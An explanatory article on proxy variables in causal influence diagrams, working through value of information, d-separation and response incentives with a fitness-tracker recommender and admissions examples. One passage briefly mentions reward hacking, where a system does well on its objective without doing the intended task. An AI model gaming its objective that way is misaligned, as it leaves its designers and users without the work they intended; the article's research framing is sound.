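# Proxy variables: when an agent has an incentive to observe or use a stand-in for its target

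## Targets, proxies and causal influence diagrams

A proxy variable is one that an agent observes, uses or optimises in place of a target variable because the two are statistically related. The target is the variable that matters to the agent's objective, or the one its designer wants it to act on, and often nobody can observe it when the agent has to decide. For example, a doctor who cannot see an infection takes the patient's temperature instead. An agent is anything that chooses among options to pursue an objective, whether a person, a firm or a trained machine-learning system.

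*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine-learning system that recommends a calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its objective. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker instead. Physical activity is the target and step count is the proxy. The step count has no value of its own in this set-up. Shaking the tracker would raise the count without making the user any more active.

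The paper doesn't give numbers for this example, but adding some makes it easier to reason about. Let activity A be high or low with probability 1/2 each. Let the step count S, also high or low, equal A with probability 0.8 for either value of A. The system makes a recommendation D, high or low, and utility U is 1 if D matches A and 0 otherwise.

### Three uses of the word "proxy"

The step count is a proxy in the sense that it is evidence for something hidden. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, a 2024 paper, describes the general practice of picking a concrete measurement to approximate a construct, which is a concept that nobody can observe or measure directly. The paper's example of a poor choice is temperature as a proxy for the "beauty" of the weather. When a proxy serves as evidence, the designer would give the agent the target itself if they could, and a closer correlation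 between proxy and target is better.

In the literature on discrimination, the problem is that a proxy correlates closely with an attribute the decision-maker may not use. For example, a lender barred from using race removes it from the data but leaves in the zip code, which in a segregated country reveals much of the same information. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy roughly as a variable that, in some context, allows one to infer another. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that even a perfect substitute can be asymmetric, so that X predicts Y in every case while Y does not predict X. Writers on discrimination often call the barred attribute the "target" too, but "sensitive attribute" is clearer because the designer does not want the agent to act on it.

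This usage of "proxy" is ambiguous. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending from the claim that a credit-scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first describes an association in the population and would be true even if no lender had ever built a model, while the second describes what a particular model does with that association.

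People also call a stand-in goal a proxy. A company wants its recommender system to show people things they will be glad to have seen, but it has no measure of that, so it trains the system to collect likes. Likes are then part of what the system optimises, which can lead to the problem that *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, describes, where a system does well on its objective without doing the intended task. Tschantz gives an example that includes both this kind of proxy and the previous one. A parole board would like to predict who will reoffend, but its records only show who was reconvicted, and some reoffenders are never caught. So it trains its model to predict reconviction. Tschantz grants that one could call this "proxying", but he sets it aside as different from the sort he is studying, the model's use of a prisoner's zip code to recreate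 race.

All of these rely on statistical dependence between two variables. They differ in whether the proxy is something the agent observes or part of the objective, and in whether the designer wants the information it carries. One variable can fill more than one role. A zip code in a lending model may be both evidence about default and a stand-in for race, and a lender who intends to use it only as evidence about default does not thereby stop it from acting as a stand-in for race.

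Proxy goals are closer to proxy evidence than they look. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer as sending the agent a message M about the true reward function r*, for instance a set of recorded choices, from which the agent constructs a proxy reward function r̂:

r* → M → r̂

The proxy reward r̂ depends on the true reward r* only through the message, so the message must be at least as long as the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. The proxy reward is evidence about the true reward, much as a step count is evidence about activity. A system that aims at fitness will stop relying on the step count if it learns that the tracker is broken, whereas a system whose objective is the step count has no reason to stop.

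### Causal graphs, and seeing as against setting

Determining when an agent has a reason to rely on a proxy requires a description of how the variables influence one another. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The parents of Y are the variables with arrows into Y, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from Y by following arrows forward. In the standard example from Judea Pearl, whose work on causality underlies this literature, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which influences whether the security company calls. The graph therefore has arrows from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call.

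The graph gives only the structure. A causal model adds, for each variable, a probability distribution given its parents, and the product of these is the joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The tracker's diagram has a single arrow from activity (A) to step count (S), so P(A, S) = P(A) · P(S | A). Activity and step count are both high with probability 0.4, both low with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1.

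Conditioning means updating on something one has seen. If the count is high, the probability that the user is active is

P(A = high | S = high) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

Intervening means reaching in and setting a variable, whatever its parents are doing. The notation is do(S = high), and it replaces the usual mechanism for S with the constant "high" while leaving every other mechanism alone. That is the shaken tracker. Since A has no arrow coming from S, nothing happens to it:

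P(A = high | do(S = high)) = 0.5.

If one intervenes on activity instead, the effect does travel along the arrow, and P(S = high | do(A = high)) is 0.8.

These answers depend on the causal graph as well as the joint distribution. The same four probabilities would also fit a world in which step counts cause activity, say because users who see a high number feel encouraged and keep moving. In that world, do(S = high) would raise the probability of high activity to 0.8. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues make the same point in *Causality* with the example of a garden sprinkler and green grass. Without the graph, we cannot tell which mechanism the intervention should replace. So the correlation between a proxy and its target does not show what will happen when somebody intervenes on the proxy.

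### When one variable carries information about another

A variable can carry information about its causes as well as its effects. For example, a step count is an effect of activity and also good evidence of it. Whether X carries information about Y also depends on what one has already observed, and a test called d-separation can determine this from the graph alone. The test covers every path between X and Y, including paths that run against the arrows, and determines whether the observed variables leave each path open. Only three patterns can occur at a node in the middle of a path, and extensions of the tracker example from the 2019 paper illustrate all of them.

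A chain is a path whose arrows all point in the same direction. Suppose the tracker's app also shows an estimated walking distance W, computed from the step count alone with some noise, so that A → S → W. The estimate is informative about activity to someone who has not seen the step count, but it adds nothing for someone who has, because observing the middle variable of a chain closes the path.

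In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause. Some kinds of exercise lead to both dirty gym clothes, C, and a high step count, which gives the fork S ← A → C. Dirty clothes are evidence of a high step count, although neither causes the other. But if one already knows how active the user was, the clothes provide no further information about the count, so observing the middle variable closes this path too.

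A collider behaves in the opposite way. Two arrows meet at the middle variable, and observing that variable opens the path between the other two. For example, the state of the tracker's firmware F and the user's activity A might both influence the count S (F → S ← A). Suppose the firmware works with probability 0.6, independently of activity. When it works, the count matches activity exactly; otherwise the count is a coin flip. The overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as before. If the count is not observed, the probability of high activity is 0.5 whether or not the firmware works. If the count is observed to be high, the probability of high activity is 0.8, which should rise to 1 on learning that the firmware works and fall to 0.5 on learning that it doesn't. Observing a descendant of the collider also opens the path. Someone who gets the security company's call but never hears the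 alarm will still think a burglary less likely on learning that there was an earthquake.

The full rule combines these patterns, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adopts its form from earlier work. A set Z of observed variables closes a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z closes every path between X and Y, Z d-separates them.

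A graph can show that a variable is useless as a proxy, but not that it is a good one. If Z d-separates X from Y, then X carries no additional information about Y once Z is known, in any model that fits the graph. If Z leaves a path open, that only means some choice of probabilities makes X informative. For example, a tracker with accuracy 0.5 has the same graph as one with accuracy 0.8, but its step count is worthless.

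### Adding a decision and an objective

A causal influence diagram (CID) adds an agent to a causal graph by sorting the graph's nodes into three types. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes are the rest of the world. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make good decisions. Everitt and his co-authors require every arrow to be causal, and instead use the diagrams to predict what a system trained on a given objective will do.

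The tracker's diagram has two chance nodes, A and S, a decision node D and a utility node U. Arrows run from A to S, because activity produces steps, and from both A and D to U, because fitness depends on whether the recommendation suits the activity. The remaining arrow runs from S to D. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. There is no arrow from A to D, so the agent needs a proxy for activity, which affects its utility but which it cannot observe before deciding.

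*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) calls the parents of a decision node observable at that decision and every other variable latent. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements such as temperature and rainfall. Sunshine influences the measurements but is latent for both the system and its developers, so the developers cannot reward the system for getting the sunshine right. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility. The fitness recommender's utility, by contrast, does depend on the activity it cannot observe. When the developers cannot observe the target either, they have to use the proxy in the objective as well as among the observations.

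A CID model supplies probabilities for every node except the decisions. The agent fills that gap with a policy, a rule π(d | observations) that gives the probability of each decision for each thing the agent might observe. With the policy in place every node has a mechanism and one can compute expected utility. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. The recommender observes one variable with two values, so it has only four policies that do not involve chance:

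| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always recommend high | 0.5 |
| Always recommend low | 0.5 |
| Recommend whatever S shows | 0.8 |
| Recommend the opposite of S | 0.2 |

Randomising between the four policies in the table only averages their figures, so following the step count is the only optimal policy. Other problems can have several. The sprinkler's owner in Hammond and colleagues' post wants green grass, which either rain or the sprinkler will produce. He should turn the sprinkler on when it is dry, but either choice is optimal when it rains. If the tracker's accuracy dropped to 0.5, all four policies in the table would earn 0.5 and be optimal, including the one that follows the useless count, so a system can depend on a variable without having any incentive to.

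### The question left open

Including an agent's objective in the diagram can show whether the agent uses a variable as a proxy, as Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate with a famous case of suspected discrimination. The University of California at Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both base admission on the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other wants to skew the student body by gender, and covertly does so by lowering admission rates in the departments that women favour. In both, gender influences department choice, which influences admission, so a plain causal graph of the applicants and the decision looks the same. Only the second university uses department choice as a proxy for gender,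 and only a diagram that includes its objective shows this difference. This limits the method, since an outsider may not know a university's objective, though the designer of a machine-learning system usually knows what objective they trained it on.

In July 2023, Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which develops this formalism, said they did not yet have a general definition of when a system has an incentive to use an observation as a proxy for another variable. They thought that two existing concepts, value of information and response incentives, gave clues but did not settle the conditions. Value of information is the gain in the best attainable expected utility from observing a variable before deciding. A response incentive is present when every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on a variable.

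Each measure assesses a single variable, but "the recommender uses step count as a proxy for activity" is a claim about how two variables are connected. It means that step count (S) is valuable to the recommender because of what it reveals about activity (A). Assessing S and A separately does not obviously establish this, since S could be valuable for some other reason.

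## Value of information: when a proxy is worth observing

An agent has a reason to observe a proxy if that helps it do better, and value of information measures how much better. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, defined the measure in 1966.

### With the observation and without it

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, start from an observation the agent already has. Let V\*(M) be the highest expected utility that any policy attains in a model M. Delete the information link from X to the decision D, change nothing else, and find the best policy again. X is material if the agent now does worse:

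V\*(M without X → D) < V\*(M)

For a variable the agent does not observe, add the missing link and then apply the same test. X has value of information if it is material in the enlarged model. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, state this as an amount:

VoI(X) = V\*(M with X → D) − V\*(M without X → D)

The value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it observes. It makes sense only for variables that are not downstream of the decision. For example, the calorie recommender cannot observe the user's resulting fitness before it makes its recommendation.

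To find the best attainable utility when there is one decision, take each thing o the agent might see, pick the decision that does best given o, and average:

V\* = Σₒ P(o) · max_d E[U | d, o]

For the tracker, where the step count S matches activity A with probability 0.8 and a matching recommendation earns 1, the four possible sets of observations give:

| The recommender observes | Best expected utility |
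|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 |
| S | 0.8 |
| A | 1 |
| A and S | 1 |

The step count is therefore worth 0.3 to a recommender that observes nothing else. Activity is worth a further 0.2 to a recommender that already has the step count. Adding the step count to activity is worth 0, because a noisy record of activity provides no useful information beyond activity itself. The value of the step count thus depends on what else the agent observes.

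This can mislead anyone who checks a system's inputs one at a time. Suppose the recommender can read the step count only from two displays, one on the user's wrist and one on their phone, which always agree. Removing either display alone causes no loss, so each observation has a value of zero and neither is material, even though the recommender relies entirely on the step count. Removing both causes a loss of 0.3.

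### Judging value from the graph

Designers often know which variables influence which without knowing the probabilities. In some cases the graph is enough to establish that an observation is worthless. With one decision, an observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here Pa_D is the set of observations, U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and ⊥ stands for d-separation. The condition means that once the agent knows its decision and all its other observations, X provides no further information about any utility that the decision affects. An observation that fails this condition is requisite. The condition considers only utility that the decision affects because information about a payoff the agent can't affect gives it no reason to decide differently.

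Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision D allows X to have positive value of information if and only if X is requisite after adding a link from X to D. If X is not requisite, it has no value of information in any model with that diagram, but if it is, we know only that it has positive value in at least one such model.

Soundness means that a nonrequisite variable has zero value of information in every model that fits the graph. If X is d-separated from the relevant utility, each possible decision has the same expected utility whatever value X takes. A decision that is best for one value of X is then best for all of them, so the agent can ignore X without loss.

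Completeness means that a requisite variable has positive value in at least one model that fits the graph. So no test that uses only the graph could correctly rule out more variables, though a test that also used the probabilities could. Completeness was harder to prove than soundness, which others had established around 2000. D-connection only guarantees that utility depends on X for some choice of probabilities, and an agent may be unable to exploit that dependence. Everitt and colleagues point out that an attempted proof from 1999 overlooked this problem.

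Their own proof closes this gap by building a model in which the agent needs X. The tracker's firmware F provides a small example, because observing the step count S opens the path F → S ← A → U. Suppose the firmware reports activity correctly half the time and reports the opposite otherwise. A recommender that sees only the count can get at most 0.5, because a high count is equally likely on active and inactive days. One that sees only the state of the firmware also gets 0.5. One that sees both can correct the inverted reports and get 1. The general proof chains together one such reversal for each collider on the path. The agent can then tell from the other observations where the signs switch along the path, but only by observing X can it distinguish the pattern from the same pattern with every sign reversed.

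The criterion gives the expected results for the tracker. If the recommender observes nothing else, the path S ← A → U from step count (S) through activity (A) to utility (U) is open, so the step count may be valuable. If the recommender also observes activity, that closes the path and the step count is nonrequisite. Activity has a direct arrow into utility, which no other observation can close.

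The walking-distance estimate W, which the app computes from the step count alone, is nonrequisite for a recommender that sees the count, however good or bad the estimate is. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues connect this to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory on which processing a signal cannot create new information about its source. But if the app shows only the estimate, the estimate becomes a proxy in its own right. Let W copy the count with probability 0.9 and reverse it otherwise. It is right about activity if both steps are right or both are wrong:

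P(W = A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

On its own, then, the estimate is worth 0.24. Adding the count to it is worth 0.06.

### Requisite but worthless

The 2019 paper also gives dirty gym clothes, C, as a clue. They might help even a recommender that has the step count, for instance if the user didn't wear the tracker at the gym. The path C ← A → U is open when the recommender observes only the step count, so the clothes meet the criterion.

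Whether they are worth anything depends on the numbers. Let the clothes match activity with probability 0.7, dirty on active days and clean on inactive ones, and let their errors be independent of the tracker's errors once activity is fixed. The four combinations give:

| Step count | Clothes | Probability of this pair | P(A = high) given the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | dirty | 0.31 | 0.90 |
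| high | clean | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| low | dirty | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| low | clean | 0.31 | 0.10 |

In every row, the better recommendation is the same as it would be with the step count alone. Clean clothes make the recommender less sure of a high count, but never unsure enough to go against it. The best expected utility is still 0.8, so observing the clothes has no value.

Observing the clothes has value under a different utility function, even though the graph and the probabilities of the observations are unchanged. Suppose the system reports a number q between 0 and 1 instead of choosing between two recommendations, and loses (q − A)², where A is 1 if activity is high and 0 if it is low. The best report is then the probability p that activity is high, and the expected loss is p(1 − p). If the system observes only the count, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it also observes the clothes,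 the expected loss averages about 0.143 over the four rows, so the value of observing them is about 0.017.

An observation has positive value when it sometimes changes which decision is best. The best choice between two options changes only when the probability crosses one half, whereas the best report under squared error changes whenever the evidence does.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that the criterion can overestimate incentives, but they expected this to be rare. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that d-connected variables are dependent for almost every choice of probabilities, and they thought his result could likely be adapted to incentives. The gym clothes example is evidence against that expectation when the agent picks from a short list of options. Observing the clothes has no value at any accuracy between 0.5 and 0.8. Rewarding one kind of correct recommendation slightly more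 than the other doesn't change that. The zero value therefore holds across a range of models and doesn't depend on two effects exactly cancelling.

Clues that add nothing individually can be useful together, so assessing each one separately can miss their value. Suppose there is a second clue, perhaps an empty water bottle, which also matches activity with probability 0.7 and errs independently of the others. This clue also adds nothing to the step count by itself. But if the clothes are clean and the bottle is full, the two together outweigh a high count, and the recommender should switch. Seeing both clues raises its best expected utility from 0.8 to 0.826.

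So a designer also needs the probabilities and the utility function to tell whether a system gains from an observation that passes the criterion.

### Value for a target nobody observes

Activity has a value of information of 0.2 for the recommender, which does not observe it. Everitt and colleagues interpret a positive value differently for observed and unobserved variables. If the agent observes the variable, its optimal decision may depend on that variable. If not, the agent would do better with access to it, and they see two ways this can show up in behaviour.

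The agent may infer a variable it doesn't observe from what it does observe, as the recommender partly infers activity from steps. If the diagram only approximates what the agent can do, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly. For example, a poker player might sneak a look at an opponent's cards, or a company might order another market analysis before committing. The poker diagram has no arrow from the opponent's cards to the player's decision because the rules forbid looking, but a player who would gain from looking may break the rules.

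This reading separates the two universities in the Berkeley example. Once the university that is filling places knows an applicant's department, it gains nothing more from learning their gender. The university that wants to skew the student body may still gain from learning gender, so it may be using the department to infer gender.

But the size of a target's value is a poor guide to how much the agent infers about it. If the tracker has accuracy p, with p at least 0.5, the step count is worth p − 0.5 and activity is worth a further 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the recommender can infer nothing from the count, and activity has its greatest value, 0.5. At p = 1, the recommender infers activity perfectly and bases its whole decision on the result, so activity has no further value. A target's value measures how much the agent would still gain from observing it after making full use of its proxies. A positive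 value gives the agent a reason to infer the target, but whether it can depends on the proxies available.

### Why a garbled copy never beats the target

In every one of these calculations the target is worth at least as much as its proxy. David Blackwell, a statistician, developed the general theory in the early 1950s, under the name of comparison of experiments. An experiment in his sense is any source of evidence about an unknown state, which one can describe by the probability of each signal given each state. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by taking the other's signal and adding noise, without looking at the state again. For the distance estimate this means

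P(w | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · q(w | s)

where the noise q depends on the step count and not on activity.

A recommender that sees the count can imitate one that sees only the estimate. It rolls a ten-sided die, deliberately misreads the count if the die comes up 1, and then does whatever the other recommender would do. Policies may involve chance, so this one is allowed, and it earns exactly as much as the policy it imitates. The best policy given the count therefore does at least as well as the best policy given only the estimate.

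The step count is in turn a garbling of activity, with noise that reverses it one time in five. By the same imitation argument, observing activity is at least as good as observing the step count for any prior probability and any set of decisions, provided that utility depends only on the decision and on activity. The argument fails without that condition. If the system's utility also included a discount that the user's insurer gives for a high count, the count would provide information about the discount that activity doesn't fully provide, and observing the count could be better.

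Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem about the state, the other is a garbling of it. When neither is a garbling of the other, which one is better depends on the problem. For example, suppose one tracker shows a high count only on active days but misses half of them, while a second catches every active day but also shows a high count on half of the inactive ones. If the recommender earns 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, each tracker gives it 0.75. If it instead loses 3 for recommending a high intake to an inactive user, the first tracker still gives 0.75, but the second gives 0.5, which the recommender could get without a tracker by always recommending a low intake. If the penalty is for recommending a low intake to an active user, the first tracker gives 0.5 and the second 0.75. A designer therefore can't always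 rank two imperfect proxies by accuracy alone.

Blackwell's ordering compares sources as alternatives and doesn't show how much a source adds to one the agent already has. Taken alone, dirty gym clothes are exactly as informative as a step count that somebody reverses one time in six, since 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. So no recommender concerned only with activity should prefer the clothes to the count. But the clothes are not computed from the count and have errors of their own, so they can add something to it under squared error, while the distance estimate never can.

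### When observing costs something

An agent that could freely observe the target would have no reason to look at a proxy that is useful only as evidence about the target. Agents often prefer the proxy because observing the target takes more money or time, or carries more risk. The definitions of materiality and value of information leave out the money, time and risk involved in adding an information link, so an analyst has to subtract these separately.

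Suppose a laboratory test would reveal the user's activity but reduce the recommender's utility by 0.25, while observing the step count carries no penalty. Running the test and then making the best recommendation yields 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, whereas following the count yields 0.8, so the recommender should use the count and skip the test. Without a tracker, it would run the test, which is worth 0.5 to an agent with no other evidence. For any penalty between 0.2 and 0.5, the tracker removes the recommender's reason to observe the target directly. The same reasoning applies to proxies of differing quality. An agent that can observe the distance estimate without penalty should accept a penalty of at most 0.06 to observe the count behind it.

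Costs can also give value to an observation that had none. The gym clothes never changed the recommendation in the match-or-miss problem, but they can change whether the test is worth buying. When the count and the clothes agree, which happens with probability 0.62, the recommender is about 90% sure and should save its money. When they disagree, it is only 63% sure, and 0.75 from the test beats 0.63 from guessing. Its best expected utility is now

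0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.75 ≈ 0.845

compared with 0.8 when it cannot see the clothes. They are worth 0.045 because they help the recommender decide when to look further.

### More than one decision

The theorem for a single decision does not cover an agent that chooses whether to buy a test and then chooses what to recommend, because those are two decisions. Systems that act repeatedly, as in reinforcement learning, face long sequences of decisions, where an observation may be valuable only because of what it lets the agent do or learn later.

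Van Merwijk and colleagues give a criterion that is complete for soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions have an order in which the agent can work out the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This condition always holds for an agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions, and it holds for some forgetful agents too. For example, it holds for the recommender with the laboratory test if the recommender remembers the count, the clothes and whether it bought the test.

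The criterion repeatedly deletes any information link that is nonrequisite for its decision, until none remains. Deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, because an observation may have mattered only through the deleted link. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound. The 2022 paper shows that it is also complete for links from chance nodes, meaning that if such a link remains after the deletions, the observation has positive value in some model that fits the graph.

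The difficulty in the proof is that a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose an agent makes an early decision D and a late decision D′, observes a coin flip X before each, and earns 1 if D′ matches X. The agent does not need to see the coin at D, because it can still match the coin at D′. To make the observation matter at D, van Merwijk and colleagues add a task at D′ that depends on the choice made at D. There are two random digits, each 0 or 1, and D determines which one the agent sees at D′. The agent then names a position and a digit. It earns one point if the digit at that position is correct and another if the position matches the coin. To be certain of two points, the agent has to reveal the digit at the position that matches the coin, so it needs to see the coin at D. If it can't, it reveals the wrong digit half the time and has to guess at D′, which lowers the best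 expected score to 1.75.

In one application, a human repeatedly suggests actions to an AI system. The human's preferences determine the system's reward, but the system cannot observe them, so the suggestions serve as a proxy. The link from each suggestion to the system's next action remains after the pruning, so the suggestions can be valuable as evidence about the reward. This formalizes an earlier claim that a system in this position can learn about its reward from the human's orders.

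The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, because the pruning criterion is incomplete there. For example, if D influences both D′ and utility, and D′ influences utility, then D counts as requisite for D′. But the agent can choose a fixed best option for D in advance, so it doesn't need to observe D when it decides D′.

Remembering a decision can be valuable when the decision depended on something the agent can no longer observe. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a minimal example. The agent sees a fair coin when it makes its first decision. When it makes its second, it sees only its first decision, and it earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If the first decision copies the coin and the second copies the first, the agent always earns 1. If it can't see its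 first decision, it earns 0.5 on average. The first decision is a proxy for the coin that the agent creates itself. It carries information about the coin only because of the agent's policy, and the best rule for the second decision depends on whether the first copied the coin or reversed it. That dependence makes the diagram insoluble, and no earlier criterion could settle whether the observation might be material.

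Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published the strongest of those criteria for insoluble diagrams in 2020. It is sound, and it can also show that certain remembered decisions are immaterial, but nobody had shown that it is complete. If any of its several conditions fails, it remains unclear whether the observation can be valuable or the criterion is just too weak to rule that out.

Carey and colleagues settle this for one of the conditions, which requires that the rule the agent follows at the decisions in question make no difference to the outcome, given the actions it takes and the information it keeps. They prove that if every decision in a diagram can affect the outcome, every observation is requisite, and a version of this condition fails for every observation, then each observation is material in some model. The models used in earlier proofs allowed side channels, in which another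 decision could depend on a hidden bit and transmit it through the action chosen, making the observation under study unnecessary. The new proof prevents this by hiding more bits than the other decision can transmit.

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), describes the result as one step closer to a complete criterion. When the paper appeared in July 2024, no one had proved that the other conditions of Lee and Bareinboim's criterion are also necessary. Carey and colleagues also present diagrams in which they found it hard to establish that an observation can be material. These diagrams might eventually show that the criterion is incomplete. So for an agent that forgets, there are still diagrams in which nobody can tell from the structure alone whether a proxy could be worth observing.

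## Response incentives: which changes the decision follows

A pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken would still fly better if they knew their altitude. Altitude therefore has a positive value of information for the pilot, even though none of their decisions can depend on it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use this case in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to argue that value of information overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. They were criticising a 2019 paper that two of them, Everitt and Shane Legg, had co-written.

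The objection also applies to the fitness tracker, since activity has the greatest value of information when the step count reveals nothing about it. Carey and colleagues propose a different measure, the response incentive, for variables an agent has the ability and a reason to respond to.

Value of information and response incentives both extend the idea of a material observation, which is one that provides useful information and influences the optimal decision. Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain that value of information extends the usefulness to variables the agent doesn't observe, while response incentives extend the influence on the decision.

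### The definition

A response incentive depends on what the agent would have decided if someone had changed one variable and all the random factors had stayed the same. Conditional probabilities aren't enough to determine this, so Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model, in which each variable other than the decision is a fixed function of its parents and its own noise term. All the randomness is in the noise terms.

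Let ε be one setting of all the noise terms. Once the agent has a policy, ε determines the decision, D(ε). Let D_x(ε) be the decision under the same noise when someone sets X to the value x. A policy responds to X if

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X.

The agent's policy stays the same throughout the intervention. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention. The definition concerns a recommender that adopted its policy for an ordinary tracker and then receives a reading from a shaken one. If the recommender had known in advance that someone would shake the tracker every day, it would have had no reason to follow the count.

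Keeping the policy fixed also avoids a difficulty with value of information when other agents are involved. Giving an agent an extra observation changes its environment, and other agents may adapt. For example, an adversary may act more cautiously if it learns that the agent knows more. Other agents cannot adapt in this way to an intervention that nobody anticipated.

### What the graph allows

The graphical test uses the minimal reduction, which is the diagram left after deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation. A diagram allows a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. So a change in X has to reach an observation that could be useful.

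The pilot's altitude fails this test because it no longer influences any instrument. The app's distance estimate fails when the recommender sees both the estimate and the step count, because the minimal reduction deletes the arrow from the estimate to the decision.

To prove that the test never misses a response incentive, it is enough to show that whenever the path is absent, some optimal policy ignores X. Replacing the nonrequisite inputs of any optimal policy with one fixed set of values that could occur produces such a policy. Those inputs provide no further information about the relevant utility once the agent has the requisite ones, so the modified policy achieves the same expected utility and is still optimal. It does not respond to X because it depends only on requisite observations, none of which X influences.

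For the converse, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which X works as a switch. A small version uses the tracker's firmware F. Let activity A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let F always be 1, and let the decision D be +1 or −1, with

S = F · A and U = A · D.

Every optimal policy copies the step count S and always earns 1. If someone sets F to 0, the count is 0 whatever the user did. The decision can no longer depend on activity, so it earns 0 on average and must differ from the original decision under some setting of the noise. Every optimal policy therefore responds to F. The general proof combines this switch with the sign reversals used to show that the test for value of information is complete.

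Observing the firmware would have no value in this model, because F never varies. So a variable can have a response incentive without carrying any information.

### Changing activity and changing only the count

In the original tracker example, with accuracy 0.8, following the step count is the only optimal policy. That policy responds to the count and also to activity, which influences the decision along the path A → S → D, so both have response incentives. The two interventions have different consequences:

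| Intervention | Probability of recommending high | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Set activity to high | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Set the count to high | 1 | 0.5 |

Making the user more active usually raises the count, and the recommendation usually rises with it. If someone shakes the tracker instead, the recommendation still follows the count even though the user's activity hasn't changed, and the recommender then does no better than chance.

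A recommender that sees only the tracker's count and one that observes activity directly would both respond to a change in activity. Shaking the tracker distinguishes them, because the one that observes activity has no use for the count and wouldn't change its recommendation. If activity changes while the count is held fixed, the recommender that sees only the count doesn't respond, which shows that activity influences its decision only through the count.

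These interventions show that the system relies on the count, but not why. Suppose a badly designed system earns 1 for matching its recommendation to the count, whatever the user did. Its optimal policy is the same as before, and it responds to every intervention in the same way. But activity does not affect its utility, so it has no reason to infer activity. To tell the two systems apart, an analyst needs to know their objectives.

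Response incentives help in the case of the wrist and phone displays that always agree. Neither display is material, and neither has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can use the other instead. But changing the underlying count changes both displays, and every optimal policy responds, so the count has a response incentive.

### Predicting grades

Everitt and colleagues apply the measure to a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions that don't treat applicants differently by race or gender. In this example, race influences which high school an applicant attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and education influences their university grade:

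race → high school → education → grade

The predictor observes high school and gender, and its utility is accuracy. Gender has no effect on school, education or grade.

Gender is a nonrequisite observation, so the minimal reduction deletes its link to the prediction and there is no response incentive on gender. The link from high school remains and completes a directed path from race to the prediction, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race, even though the predictor does not observe race.

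The example has no numbers, but adding some makes it easier to see how the incentive arises. Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools, one strong and one weak. Applicants from group 1 attend the strong school with probability 0.8, and those from group 2 with probability 0.2. A student from the strong school gets a good grade with probability 0.7, and one from the weak school with probability 0.3. The predictor earns 1 for each correct prediction of "good" or "bad". The best policy is to predict "good" for the strong school and "bad" for the weak one, which is right 70% of the time. This policy predicts "good" for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2.

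This policy violates counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017. Roughly, a decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different. Formally, for an attribute with actual value a and any alternative a′, a policy is counterfactually fair if

Pr(D_a′ = d | observations, a) = Pr(D = d | observations, a)

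for every decision d and every set of observations that can occur together with a. To compute the left-hand side, one first updates the probabilities of the noise terms on what is known about the person. One then sets the attribute to a′ and works out the decision.

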